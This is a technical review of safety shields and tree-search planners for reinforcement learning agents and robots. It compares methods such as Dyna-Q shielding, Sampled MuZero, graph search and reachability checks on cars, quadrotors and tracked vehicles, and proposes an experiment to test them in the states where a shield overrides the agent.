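The shield that Jin and colleagues designed for grid worlds does consider the goal. It works with Dyna-Q, a learning method that stores the Q-function as a table and also uses a model of the environment to practise on imagined moves. If the agent's policy would become unsafe within the next N steps, the shield does the following:

1. It copies the part of the Q-table that covers every cell the agent can reach within N + 1 steps.
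2. It picks a random cell within N steps and a random action there. If the action is unsafe, it replaces it with a safe one.
3. It uses the model to predict the result and updates the copied Q-value of the action it first picked.
4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 many times, it takes the best action according to the copy.

The agent uses a copy of its Q-table to estimate what each action is worth after the shield's corrections. If driving towards a wall only leads to a forced stop, the Q-value of that action falls and another route looks better. After carrying out one action, the agent starts again with its original table.

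Jin and colleagues trained an agent in two grids and then changed each one. In one, they put obstacles across the route the agent had learned. In the other, they closed a gate on the route until the third time step. The table gives the agent's average path length as a multiple of the shortest possible length, and the average computing time per step.

| Method | Path, blocked route | Time | Path, closed gate | Time |
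|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield that only stops the agent | Never arrived | – | 1.000 | 0.75 s |
| Agent retrained in the changed grid | 1.000 | 0.72 s | 1.354 | 0.73 s |
| Predictive shield, N = 0 | Never arrived | – | 1.073 | 0.86 s |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.062 | 1.15 s | 1.058 | 0.94 s |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.046 | 1.76 s | 1.050 | 0.97 s |

On the blocked route, looking one step further ahead let the agent find a nearly optimal path instead of going around in circles. A horizon of two steps brought little further improvement. The remaining gap of about 5% comes from the random actions the agent sometimes takes to escape loops.

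In the gate simulation, the simplest shield did best because it made the agent wait and the gate soon opened. The predictive shield treats a closed gate as permanently closed, so it sent the agent on a detour and turned it back when the gate opened. Jin and colleagues point out that waiting would be the wrong choice if the gate stayed closed until the seventh step or later.

The shield accounts for only part of the time per step, which seems long for such small grids. Even the retrained agent, which only looks up its next action in a table, took 0.72 seconds. On the blocked route, the shield added about 0.43 seconds with a one-step horizon and 1.05 seconds with a two-step horizon, an increase of 2.4 times. The number of cells within reach grows from 5 to 13, or 2.6 times, so the added time grew about as fast as the area the shield had to cover.

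This growth is far slower than that of a tree. Within ten steps, an agent with five possible actions can reach at most 221 cells on an open grid, but there are 9.8 million possible sequences of ten actions. The table stores one set of values per cell, however many paths lead there. A robot with a continuous position and speed almost never returns to exactly the same state, so a planner can't combine paths this way unless it divides the space into cells. Jin and colleagues warn that a fine division can produce too many cells to handle.

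### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues compared the three ways of correcting an agent's actions on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and keeping a quadrotor hovering, both under random disturbances. The quadrotor could move only in a vertical plane, so it had six state variables and two controls. All the shields used the same set of safe states, which a separate program had computed in advance. The researchers trained agents with five learning algorithms and repeated each training run ten times.

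None of the shielded agents ever left the safe states, while the agents without a shield did so even after training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones gave higher average rewards than masking or projection and needed fewer interventions. With projection, small rounding errors could leave the optimisation problem without a solution, and the program then had to reuse an earlier solution or call a failsafe controller. Masking was easy to implement for a short list of actions but had mixed results with the quadrotor's continuous controls.

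A simple failsafe action combined with a penalty for each intervention was also among the best methods. Searching for a better replacement may still help in other tasks. Both simulated tasks require the machine to stay near a resting point, so an action that restores safety usually also brings it closer to the goal. By contrast, the safest action for a robot in front of a box takes it no closer to its goal. Krasowski and colleagues say it is still unclear how much the choice of replacement matters in more complex tasks.

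Krasowski and colleagues also found that agents did best when they stored the proposed action with a penalty. Storing both the rejected proposal and its replacement, which is close to what DMPS does, lowered the performance of agents whose shield replaced actions. The effect was strong with PPO, which is designed to train on data from its current policy. They recommend storing the replacement only with algorithms that can learn from other policies' actions. TD3, which DMPS uses, is one of these, so the result may not apply to DMPS.

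### What a search adds

None of these experiments shows that search makes a system safer than a simple rule that uses the same safety check. Bonanni and colleagues also tested a planner that removed the same unsafe headings and then chose one towards the goal, without any search. It had no collisions either, and it reached the goal in 70% of the runs, compared with about 80% for the tree search. That difference of about five runs in 50 could be due to chance, although the tree search did about equally well with every number of simulations.

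The search tree may have contributed little to that difference. With ten simulations, the search can add at most ten nodes, often too few to try each safe action once. Most of the look-ahead then happened in the playouts, where the robot usually headed for the goal. The discount factor was 0.7, so a reward ten steps away kept less than 3% of its value.

Search helps most when the obvious safe action leads to a dead end. The agent on the blocked route needed a one-step horizon to arrive, and DMPS improved most on MPS in tasks where most MPS agents got stuck. When the path soon clears, as at the gate, a fixed backup such as stopping can work just as well with much less computation.

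Tree search's advantage over an optimiser is harder to judge, because none of these experiments gave both planners the same goal, safety check and time limit. Part of the difference between DMPS and a predictive safety filter is in their objectives, and an optimiser could also maximise reward and use a Q-function to value the end of its plan. However, it might settle on a route on the wrong side of an obstacle, whereas a tree search can compare routes on both sides.

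## Tree search in high-dimensional control tasks

Researchers have used a tree search that tries 20 actions per node to teach a simulated humanoid with 21 controls to run. Such searches draw their samples from a trained policy, so they choose among actions that are already fairly good. With uniform random sampling, a search would need about 36,000 samples per node to find a good action for six controls, and about 10¹⁵ for 21.

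The experiments below measure only the reward an agent earns for walking, running or reaching. Nothing checks its actions for safety, and falling over only lowers its reward or ends the episode.

### Sampling from the learned policy

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learns a model of its environment and runs its tree search inside that model. It lists every possible action at each new node, which is feasible for the 362 moves in Go but not for a robot's continuous actions. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, which instead draws K actions from the policy network. At the root, it adds noise to the policy so that the search sometimes tries unlikely actions.

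Drawing actions this way requires a correction. MuZero's search follows the action with the highest

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

where Q(a) is the action's average value so far, P(a) is the probability the policy gives it, n(a) is its number of visits, N is the total for all actions at the node, and c controls exploration. If the search draws its actions from the policy and then also weights them by P(a), it counts the policy's preferences twice.

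Suppose the policy gives 80% of its probability to the left half of the steering range and 20% to the right half, spread evenly within each. Of 20 samples, about 16 will be on the left and four on the right. Each left-hand sample is also four times as probable as each right-hand one, so weighting by P(a) would reduce the right half's share of the exploration bonus from 20% to 6%.

Sampled MuZero weights each sampled action by its probability under the policy, P(a), times its share of the samples, divided by the probability of drawing it. When the samples come straight from the policy, the two probabilities cancel, so 20 different actions each get a weight of 1/20. After the search, the network is trained to match the search's visit counts, so the next search starts from better proposals. Over millions of training steps, this process can find good actions that would be nearly impossible to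 find in one search.

Hubert and colleagues prove that the result approaches that of a search over all actions as K grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The error also depends on the policy, and can be very large if the policy gives low probability to actions that a full search would rate highly.

### From three samples to 56 controls

In Go, sampling 50 of the 362 moves worked nearly as well as a full search. In the video game Ms. Pacman, sampling three of the 18 actions was nearly enough, but sampling two was not. For the humanoid with 21 controls, Hubert and colleagues divided each control into seven settings, which gives about 5.6 × 10¹⁷ combinations. The main experiments used 20 samples per node and 50 simulations per move. In a separate test on running, three samples were enough to learn a good policy, and using more than ten brought no further improvement.

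Sampled MuZero also controlled a humanoid with 56 action dimensions, which had to run past walls, jump gaps and reach targets. It beat previously published results using less than a tenth as much interaction with the environment, although Hubert and colleagues trained only one agent per task.

The search ran only 50 simulations across 20 first actions, an average of 2.5 each, so it could look several steps ahead along only a few of them. Much of the skill must have been in the networks. The main competitors, DMPO and D4PG, act without a search, but they also learn differently, so the comparison doesn't show how much searching before each action contributed.

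Hubert and colleagues also tested the method on control tasks with delays, missing observations and random disturbances. The table compares its scores with those of the best of three competitors:

| Difficulty | Walker, Sampled MuZero | Walker, best competitor | Humanoid, Sampled MuZero | Humanoid, best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 960 | 512 | 289 | 103 |
| Medium | 449 | 94 | 109 | 1.3 |
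| Hard | 71 | 63 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

Sampled MuZero led by a large margin at the first two levels, but at the hardest level no method got the humanoid to do anything useful. A shield on a physical machine must handle the same kinds of complications.

### Merging similar states

A search can also manage without a trained policy if it reuses what it learns in one branch for similar states in others. Kujanpää, Babadi and colleagues (2022), in *Continuous Monte Carlo Graph Search*, replace the tree with a graph that has one layer for each future time step. Each node represents a group of similar states and has its own bell curve of promising actions. The search repeats these steps:

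1. Starting at the root, it usually draws an action from the node's bell curve. In the other 30% of cases it picks one of the node's three best actions so far and changes it slightly.
2. It simulates the action and moves to the node in the next layer whose states most resemble the result.
3. At the end of the graph, it takes five random actions and adds up the rewards along the whole path.
4. It refits the bell curves of the nodes it visited to the best 10% of their actions.

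The graph grows slowly. The search adds a layer once the last one has received more than 50 visits. It allows each layer at most one node per 50 visits, so after 300 visits a layer has at most six nodes. By comparison, the fifth level of a full tree with ten actions per node has 100,000 nodes.

Using several nodes per layer helps when there are several good routes. The cross-entropy method, a common alternative to tree search, samples whole sequences of actions, keeps the best ones and fits a single Gaussian to them for each time step. If half of the best sequences go left around a box and half go right, the average of the two routes goes into the box.

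Kujanpää and colleagues built a small test of this problem. An agent picks a sequence of five numbers and receives half the reward if all of them are more than 1 away from zero, and the full reward if they also have the same sign. Graph search earned the full reward in 99% of runs. Picking sequences at random and keeping the best one did so in 89%, and the cross-entropy method, which fits a single distribution to its best samples, in 57%.

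Graph search was then compared with three continuous tree searches and two optimisers, the cross-entropy method and CMA-ES. The tasks included steering between obstacles, reaching past obstacles with arms of 15 or 30 joints, and standard walking and balancing tasks. Graph search performed best on average at every simulation budget, though CMA-ES did better on two of the walking and running robots. The tree searches did well on tasks with few controls and rare rewards but struggled with many controls, especially on the two-legged walker. Progressive widening was not enough to make up for this.

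Graph search also worked with a model learned from camera images. It averaged 856 points over seven tasks, compared with 815 for the cross-entropy method with the same computing time. CMA-ES failed in this setting because it exploited errors in the model.

A shield could use this graph, but it would have to test individual states rather than groups, because two states a few centimetres apart can belong to the same node even though the robot can still brake in only one of them. With an exact, deterministic simulator, the search returns the first action of the best path it has simulated, so the shield could already have tested every state on that path. With a learned or random model, Kujanpää and colleagues return an average of the best actions. The search may never have simulated that average action, which could lead the robot into the box between two good routes.

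### Optimising whole sequences

Trajectory optimisation treats a plan as one list of numbers and improves the whole list at once, so, like RAMPS, it avoids the exponential growth of a search tree. For 21 controls and six steps, the list has 126 numbers.

*EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) plans with model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which resembles the cross-entropy method. For each decision, the planner samples 512 sequences of six actions, including 24 from the learned policy. It scores each sequence by its predicted rewards plus a learned estimate of later rewards, then shifts its sampling towards the best 64. It repeats this six times, or eight times for machines with more than 20 controls. Eight rounds require about 25,000 predicted steps, each computed with four learned models.

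The method was tested on the DeepMind Control Suite and HumanoidBench, two collections of simulated control tasks, and reached the final performance of its predecessor, BMPC, with 57% fewer training steps.

A strong planner also exploits errors in its model. If the model or the value estimate is too optimistic about a sequence of actions, the planner picks that sequence because it looks best. Evers and colleagues limit this by averaging over the four models and over value estimates taken after one to six steps. When they compute training targets for the policy, they can also subtract a penalty where the estimates disagree. In a test on eight tasks, this penalty helped only in those where an episode can end early, such as when a robot falls. Penalizing uncertain estimates therefore seems most useful when mistakes can't be undone, which is the situation a shield is meant to handle.

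### The strongest tree-search results

*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) appears to report the best published scores for tree search on these tasks. Its method divides each control into 31 settings. For each control, it adds random noise to the policy's preference for every setting and keeps the top eight. The first choices for all the controls form one candidate action, the second choices form another, and so on.

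A tree search with 16 simulations then picks the best of the eight candidates. The method shifts its sampling towards that candidate's settings and neighbouring ones, keeps the candidate, draws seven new ones and searches again. For the humanoid with 21 controls, it tries at most 15 of about 2 × 10³¹ possible first actions.

The table shows results on seven tasks with simulated dogs and humanoids, where the maximum score is 1,000. TD-MPC2 uses the same kind of trajectory optimisation as Evers and colleagues. The new method builds on EZ-M, a tree-search system.

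| Method | Mean of seven tasks | Dog running | Humanoid running |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 535 | 229 | 190 |
| EZ-M, trained on one task at a time | 530 | 242 | 153 |
| EZ-M, trained on many tasks together | 699 | 406 | 259 |
| Iterative Gumbel planning | 811 | 613 | 369 |

These scores average the highest return from each training run, so they are higher than an agent would typically achieve. When EZ-M learned one task at a time, it did about as well as TD-MPC2, so much of its lead over trajectory optimisation probably comes from multi-task training rather than tree search.

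The form of the policy also affects performance. Earlier systems of this kind represent the policy as a bell curve for each control. The action the search selects is often far from the centre of the curve, so training on it widens the curve and makes the robot's movements jerky. With the same numbers of candidates, simulations and rounds, a bell-curve version scored about 139 to 150 points lower on each of the three humanoid tasks.

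On 14 HumanoidBench tasks, the new method had a normalised score of 0.743. BRC, which doesn't plan, scored 0.576 with about 60 times as many network parameters. But the new method did worse than the strongest competitor at crawling, sitting and balancing. That is a concern for shielding, because a backup policy for a humanoid would also have to bring it into a stable posture and keep it there.

The comparison did not include the newer optimiser from Evers and colleagues, who measure their scores relative to BMPC. So it is unclear whether tree search or an optimiser currently performs better on these benchmarks.

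A task's difficulty doesn't depend only on its number of controls. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) adds noise to the actions, motion and observations of simulated robots. Its search scored 3.1 times as high as UCT on a humanoid with 17 controls and 376 state variables. In the same tests, a search that divides the action range into Voronoi cells did 2.8 times better than UCT on the humanoid but 12.7 times worse on a hopping robot with only three controls. The paper attributes this failure to the method's assumption that outcomes are predictable.

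### Planning times and graphics processors

Few of these papers give the time for a single decision. Kujanpää and colleagues give average times for a budget of 2,500 simulated steps, apparently per decision:

| Planner | Average time |
|---|---|
| Random sequences | 2.10 s |
| Tree search with progressive widening | 2.38 s |
| Cross-entropy method | 2.44 s |
| Graph search | 2.64 s |

Even the random planner took 80% as long as graph search, so the simulator must have taken up most of the time. None of these programs was fast enough to control a robot that acts every half second.

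Learned models can be much faster because a graphics processor can evaluate hundreds of sequences at once. Evers and colleagues needed 47 minutes of training per 100,000 decisions on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor. If the agent made these decisions one at a time, each took an average of 28 milliseconds, including planning and network updates. DMPS took 0.4 seconds per plan on one processor core, with an exact simulator and a safety test for every action.

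Tree search is harder to speed up this way because its rounds depend on one another. *TransZero* (2025) replaces MuZero's step-by-step model with a transformer that can predict a whole subtree at once. This made planning up to 11 times faster, but only on small grid worlds and a simple lunar-landing game. *Array-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Ragan and Hadaegh, 2025) keeps the ordinary search but stores the tree in arrays so that the processor handles fewer conditional branches. Its scaling with search depth was up to 2.8 times better than an equivalent tree-based program's.

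Another approach simulates many possible futures in parallel, periodically dropping the poor ones and copying the good ones. After several rounds, all the survivors may descend from the same first action, so the planner has no alternative first actions to compare. *Twice-Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search* (Oren, de Vries and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem and reports better results than a popular modern tree search on both discrete and continuous tasks. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) also runs on graphics processors and handles continuous controls by sampling from the policy, as Sampled MuZero does. Its timing tests average 100 runs per setting, but a shield's designer would need to know the slowest run.

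Computing requirements also affect which method researchers choose. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) describes the original MuZero as extremely compute-intensive and, as far as its authors know, without a reliable open-source replication. The paper's experiments used trajectory optimisation.

A shield could use only some of these speedups. One that offers a hard guarantee couldn't use TransZero's, which depends on a learned model, because the guarantee requires an exact model. A graphics processor could run the backup test for many candidate actions at once, but each test would still have to simulate the backup policy one step at a time.

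### Proposals from a policy that has just failed

In a benchmark, the search samples from the policy in every state, and the policy's actions are usually roughly right. DMPS runs the search only after the shield has rejected the policy's action, which happens in the states where the policy is worst.

The choice of sampling distribution can matter a lot for the robot 5 metres from the wall, which has to brake at 0.94 metres per second squared or harder. Suppose the policy's action is to hold speed, and the search samples accelerations from a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5. Only 3% of samples are safe, so there is a 74% chance that none of ten samples is safe. If the ten samples are drawn uniformly between −2 and +2, that chance falls to about 5%.

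Training should improve the actions the policy proposes. Banerjee and colleagues penalise each rejected action and let the agent learn from the action that replaces it, so the policy practises at the edge of the safe region. But as the policy improves, the shield rejects fewer of its actions, and the remaining rejections come from situations the policy hasn't mastered.

With many controls, even a bad proposal can be a useful starting point. Suppose a machine has six motors, each with a safe range as narrow as the robot's, and the policy has set five of them correctly. If the search resets one randomly chosen motor to a random value, about 4% of samples are safe. Ten samples include at least one safe one 36% of the time, compared with less than 1% if the search sets all six motors at random.

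Choosing each control separately can also cause problems. If a machine can escape to the left or the right, but all six motors have to agree on the direction, independent choices with equal odds will agree in only 1 of 32 samples on average. *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* acknowledges that its method, which treats each control separately, can produce poor proposals when the controls depend strongly on one another.

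### Values and models near danger

The agent's value estimates are also likely to be worst near danger, because a well-shielded agent rarely visits such states. The search then adds to the error by picking the action with the highest estimate. Suppose ten safe actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest estimate will be about 15 points too high on average, or about 25 points with 100 actions. Trying more actions therefore helps only if the estimates are accurate enough to tell them apart.

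A learned model creates a more serious problem. MuZero trains its model to predict rewards, values and good actions, so its internal description of a state may not include the robot's exact position. Without it, a shield can't prove that the robot is able to stop. Even a model that predicts positions has some error, which is enough to void the hard guarantee.

### Keeping the check separate

None of this has to make the shield unsafe, because DMPS already keeps its safety test separate from the agent's estimates. The learned policy can propose actions and the learned values can rank them, as long as the robot carries out only actions that pass a test with an exact model.

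The search can also include the backup action among the candidates at every node. This action always passes the test, so the search always finds at least one acceptable action. It can also consider plans such as braking for one step and then steering around the obstacle. The remaining candidates could mix samples from the policy, small changes to its rejected action and uniform samples. Sampled MuZero's correction works with any sampling distribution that covers the whole range of actions, but it requires the probability of drawing each action, so an action that the search always includes would need its own weight.

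A planner can use learned proposals without a learned model. *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions* (2026) uses a policy to suggest actions and a physics simulator to compute their results. A shield could do the same, or it could plan with a fast learned model and use the exact simulator only to test the first action. Testing 15 first actions, each followed by up to 20 steps of a backup policy, takes up to 315 simulated steps. That is about 3 milliseconds if each step takes 10 microseconds, but 0.3 seconds if each takes a millisecond, as it roughly did for Kujanpää and colleagues.

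This reply preserves the guarantee but doesn't show that the search would be useful. If every proposal except the backup action fails the test, the robot brakes, as it would without a search. If some pass but the values rank them badly, the robot could make even less progress than by braking.

### An experiment to decide it

No published experiment appears to have compared these planners in the states where a shield has to override the agent's action. A suitable test could use a simulated robot with two wheels and zero, one or two seven-joint arms, giving 2, 9 or 16 controls. Its backup policy could be to brake every motor, whereas a backup policy is much harder to define for a humanoid that can fall over. The obstacles should move predictably so that the model stays exact.

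The researchers would first train an agent with DMPS and then stop its learning. They would record many states in which the shield rejects the agent's action, and an equal number of ordinary states. From each state, they would run a graph search, a trajectory optimiser and three tree searches, one with uniform samples, one with samples from the policy and one with a mixture of both. All five methods would have the same objective, safety test and time limit, and could choose the backup action. A very long search from each state would estimate the best possible recovery.

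The main results would be how much reward each planner loses compared with that long search and how often it finds something better than braking. If sampling from the policy beats uniform sampling by a wide margin in ordinary states but not in the rejected ones, the benchmark results don't carry over to shielding. If sampling from the policy still performs better with 16 controls, and the slowest decision is fast enough for the robot, a tree-search shield could work with many more controls than the two that Banerjee and colleagues tested.

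## Tests on recorded movement and physical machines

Researchers have used tree search to fly a quadrotor and to correct a human driver's mistakes. The fastest of these planners produced a new plan every tenth of a second. But the machines had at most four controls, and none had to avoid people. Other studies have tested safety checks with recorded pedestrians or unpredictable drivers, but only the pedestrian test included a tree search.

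### Recorded pedestrians

Sheng and colleagues tested their conformal shield by replaying the paths of real pedestrians from three datasets, ETH, Hotel and GC. A simulated robot had to cross each scene on a grid. It could move in four directions, usually travelled two cells at a time, and knew its own position only to within a block of four cells. The shield was guaranteed to keep the robot at least half a cell from every pedestrian 95% of the time on average.

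The table shows results for the most crowded version of each scene, averaged over 100 runs. The percentages are the share of time the robot kept its distance, and the times are how long it took to arrive. The simpler shield used the same predictions of people's movements but added no margin for error.

| Scene | Pedestrians | Tree search without a shield | Shield without a margin | Conformal shield |
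|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 65 | 87.2%, 21.2 s | 94.3%, 21.9 s | 96.7%, 22.6 s |
| Hotel | 55 | 92.1%, 20.2 s | 95.7%, 20.3 s | 98.2%, 20.3 s |
| GC | 200 | 89.5%, 39.6 s | 93.1%, 65.7 s | 95.1%, 74.3 s |

The conformal shield met its 95% target in all nine versions of the scenes, with rates between 95.1% and 98.8%. The rate was lowest in the most crowded version. The results include no error estimates, so the true rate in that version could be slightly below 95%.

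In GC, the share of time the robot spent too close to someone fell partly because the trips took almost twice as long. Without a shield, the robot was too close for 10.5% of 39.6 seconds, or about 4.2 seconds per trip. The conformal shield reduced this to about 3.6 seconds, but the simpler shield raised it to about 4.5 seconds, so a guarantee about the share of time can make a slow trip look safer than it is. In the ETH and Hotel scenes, the conformal shield cut the number of seconds spent too close by more than 70%.

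In the most crowded scene, the robot's closest approach to a pedestrian averaged a quarter of a cell, half the required distance, so a typical trip must have included at least one violation. Sheng and colleagues don't report how many of the violations were collisions.

The search without a shield was also a weak baseline. It gained 1,000 points for arriving and lost 10 for a collision and 1 for every step, so a detour of more than ten steps to avoid one collision would have lowered its score.

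Each decision took 0.35 seconds on a laptop, including 0.07 seconds for the shield. This is fast enough for a slow robot, but the planner only had to choose among four moves. Sheng and colleagues leave continuous spaces and physical robots to future work.

The recorded pedestrians couldn't react to the robot, so the measured rates could be too low or too high. A recorded person may walk straight through a waiting robot that a live pedestrian would have stepped around, but nobody in the recordings gathers around the robot and blocks its way.

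### Checking cars against other traffic

Set-based checks have a longer history on real roads than tree search. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) describes test drives with an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University. The check allows for sensor noise, disturbances and some uncertainty about road users' starting positions.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) turns this kind of check into a safety layer that works with existing motion planners. The layer tests each intended route for legal safety. If the route fails, the car follows a fallback plan, which has the same role as the backup policy in MPS.

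The evidence for this layer comes from simulations of everyday traffic. In *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, an announcement by the Technical University of Munich, Althoff says the layer prevented accidents, brought the car to a safe stop in emergencies and did not make it drive worse. The last claim is the most relevant to the frozen-robot problem, but he gives no figure for how often the layer blocked a useful manoeuvre.

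Krasowski combined set-based prediction with reinforcement learning. One agent in her dissertation learns to change lanes while a program uses the predicted traffic to identify safe actions. According to Krasowski, numerical tests confirmed her methods' safety guarantees during and after training, and the agents typically learned at least as fast as agents that were only penalised for unsafe behaviour. She also ran two of her general methods on physical machines and found them fast enough for real-time use.

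### A full-size car and an unpredictable driver

In *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020) tested a Hamilton-Jacobi check on a full-size automated car. The car and another vehicle started side by side and had to swap lanes within a limited distance. The other vehicle was either a virtual car that a person steered with a joystick or a one-tenth-scale radio-controlled car. Its driver sometimes swerved carelessly into the automated car's path.

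The check relies on a table that Leung and colleagues computed in advance. Its seven variables describe the cars' relative position and heading, their speeds and how fast the automated car is turning. For each combination of these variables, the table gives the smallest distance between the cars if the other driver tries to cause a collision and the automated car responds as well as it can. A negative distance means the other driver could force the cars to overlap.

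The car uses this table 100 times per second:

1. It looks up the value for the current situation.
2. If the value is 0.05 metres or less, it restricts its steering and acceleration to commands that would not lower the value further, even if the other driver did the worst possible thing.
3. From these commands, it picks the one that best follows the route from its ordinary planner.

The automated car avoided collisions, but the value fell below zero in every test. In one run with the virtual car, the value dropped from about 0.5 to −0.3 within a few tenths of a second. At that point, a hostile driver could have made the cars overlap by 30 centimetres.

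The main reason was that the table was based on a model in which the car could change its steering angle instantly. Turning the wheels from one limit to the other actually took about two seconds, during which the car travels 16 metres at 8 metres per second, the average speed in these tests. The optimiser that chose the commands could also break the safety restriction in exchange for a penalty, which ensured that it always had a solution. The car therefore had no hard guarantee, although the method could provide one with an exact model.

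A wider safety margin would not have solved the problem. The car would have had to react at a value above 0.5 to give the steering enough time. But the value was already about 0.5 when the cars were driving normally side by side, so the check would have blocked the lane swap even with a cooperative driver. With the margin of 0.05, the other car could make the automated car swerve by driving slightly off-centre in its own lane. Leung and colleagues don't report how often these unnecessary swerves happened.

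They also compared three ways of responding to danger. One controller ignored the table and followed the planned route. Another switched to the strongest possible evasive manoeuvre, much as MPS switches to its backup policy. It was the safest by their measure, but it often braked hard and swerved sharply. A third chose among all the safe commands, and it was almost as safe as the second and drove almost as smoothly as the first. This supports the main idea of DMPS, that a shield should choose its replacement action with the task in mind, although this controller used optimisation instead of tree search.

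Two of their simulations show when looking further ahead helps. In one, the car had to avoid a wall at the side of the road. When it applied a Hamilton-Jacobi check to its next few commands, it reacted at the last moment and braked almost to a stop. When it applied the check along its whole planned route, it steered smoothly back onto the road. In the other, the car planned around another vehicle by assuming that the vehicle would keep its speed and heading, but the vehicle turned towards the car and they collided. A longer plan is useful around a wall, whose position is certain, but it can be dangerous if it depends on a single guess about what a driver will do.

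A tree-search shield could use such a table to test the robot's next action without simulating a backup policy. But the table covers only two vehicles. It has about ten million grid points, spaced a coarse 2.5 metres apart along the road, and took 70 hours to compute on an eight-core processor. Including a third vehicle at the same grid spacing would add four variables and multiply the number of points by about 13,700. If computing time grew in proportion, the new table would take about 109 years to compute.

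### Fewer and longer branches

Riviere, Lathrop and Chung (2024), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search with Spectral Expansion for Planning with Dynamical Systems*, avoid the problem of sampling many controls at random by working out which movements come most naturally to the machine. At each node, their search does the following:

1. It approximates the machine's motion over the next H time steps with linear equations.
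2. It computes which states the machine could reach with a fixed amount of control effort. For linear equations, these states form an ellipsoid.
3. It uses both ends of each axis of the ellipsoid as targets.
4. It simulates a feedback controller that steers the full nonlinear model towards each target, and it stores each resulting path as a branch.

In symbols, the two targets for axis i are

z₀ ± √λᵢ · vᵢ

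Here z₀ is the state the machine would reach with no control input, vᵢ is the direction of the axis and √λᵢ is half its length. The vᵢ and λᵢ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of a matrix called the controllability Gramian, which gives the method its name.

The search tree for a machine with n state variables has at most 2n branches at each node. A robot arm with six joints, for example, has 12 state variables (an angle and a speed for each joint), so each node has at most 24 branches. Trying every combination of five settings per joint would take 15,625. Each branch also lasts for H steps, so the tree needs fewer levels to cover the same number of steps.

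However, the search can only combine these movements. Riviere and colleagues prove that its value estimate approaches the best possible value as the number of simulations ℓ grows, but only up to a lasting error. The rest of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√ℓ. Longer branches make this part shrink faster but increase the lasting error. A shield would also have trouble because the best safe action often lies at the edge of the safe range, where the nearest branch may be unsafe.

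### A quadrotor and tethered spacecraft

Riviere and colleagues tested the search on three kinds of physical machine:

| Machine | State variables | Controls | Length of each plan | Time between plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 12 | 4 | 10 s | 5 s |
| Tracked vehicle | 5 | 2 | 1.6 s | 0.1 s |
| Two tethered spacecraft and their target | 28 | 4 | – | – |

The quadrotor flew in a space 3 metres across, with strong gusts of wind and balls floating on columns of air. It had to find an order in which to visit four targets, and it reached all of them in 37 seconds. The safety proofs treat computation as instantaneous, so to allow for the computing time in practice, the program predicted where the quadrotor would be when the next plan was due and planned from there.

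Five seconds between plans would be too long near people, since someone walking at 1 metre per second could cross the test area in three seconds. The planner received the positions of the obstacles and did not compute reachable sets for them. Its wind model was a neural network, which rules out a hard guarantee. Riviere and colleagues also helped the search by adding a branch towards the nearest target and leaving out some of the natural movements.

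In the spacecraft test, two thruster-driven robots floated on air bearings above a very flat floor. They had to catch a third robot in a net between them and push it in a chosen direction. The 28 state variables were the positions and velocities of all three robots and of four points on the net. The search succeeded in all four trials, so the large number of state variables didn't make planning impractical. But these robots moved at no more than about a quarter of a metre per second, and their task required contact with another object, which a shield is meant to prevent.

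None of the physical tests compared the search with another planner. Riviere and colleagues made that comparison for a simulated glider, which had to watch a target and return to rising air before it lost too much height. Tree searches that chose actions in ordinary ways performed poorly. Picking at random among the natural movements worked well, and with longer branches it beat the tree search with shorter branches. They conclude that the choice of branches matters more than the method of searching them.

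### Correcting a human driver

The tracked vehicle test was the closest to shielding. A professional driver steered the vehicle around a course with slippery slopes, ramps and narrow passages, and deliberately tried to cause accidents. About every ten seconds, the test program also switched a limit on the drive motors on or off. The search looked for a safe plan that stayed close to the driver's commands, so the driver had the role that the learning agent has in DMPS.

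The reward for each time step was

1 − 0.8 · (v − v_d)² − 0.6 · (ω − ω_d)²

or zero if this was negative. Here v and ω are the vehicle's speed and turning rate, and v_d and ω_d are what the driver asked for. If the driver wants to go straight ahead at 1 metre per second, slowing down to 0.25 metres per second earns 0.55 per step, while stopping earns only 0.2. The search therefore prefers to creep forward if it can do so safely. In one passage with less than 5 centimetres to spare, the vehicle slowed down by this amount and turned to avoid the walls without any new command from the driver.

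The search was fast enough because it had few options. Only two of the vehicle's five axes were controllable at any moment, which left four useful branches. Each branch lasted two time steps, so a 16-step plan had eight decisions and there were about 65,000 possible plans. Trying five settings for each of the two controls at every step would have given about 2 × 10²² plans. The program ran on the vehicle's onboard computer, and an optimiser then smoothed the chosen plan.

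In the run that Riviere and colleagues selected for publication, the driver had six safety violations (collisions or tipping over) when driving alone and none with the search. According to a footnote, the vehicle did collide after someone mistakenly switched off the automatic system for a few seconds. The planner wasn't at fault, but a safety system on a real machine has to allow for such mistakes.

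The search itself offers weaker protection than DMPS because it doesn't test whether the vehicle could still stop safely after each action. Riviere and colleagues acknowledge that the search can return an unsafe plan if it runs out of time, though they say this didn't happen in practice. They also point out that a large enough bonus for reaching the end of a plan would ensure that the best plan is safe, if a safe plan exists, but the bonus was zero in their experiments.

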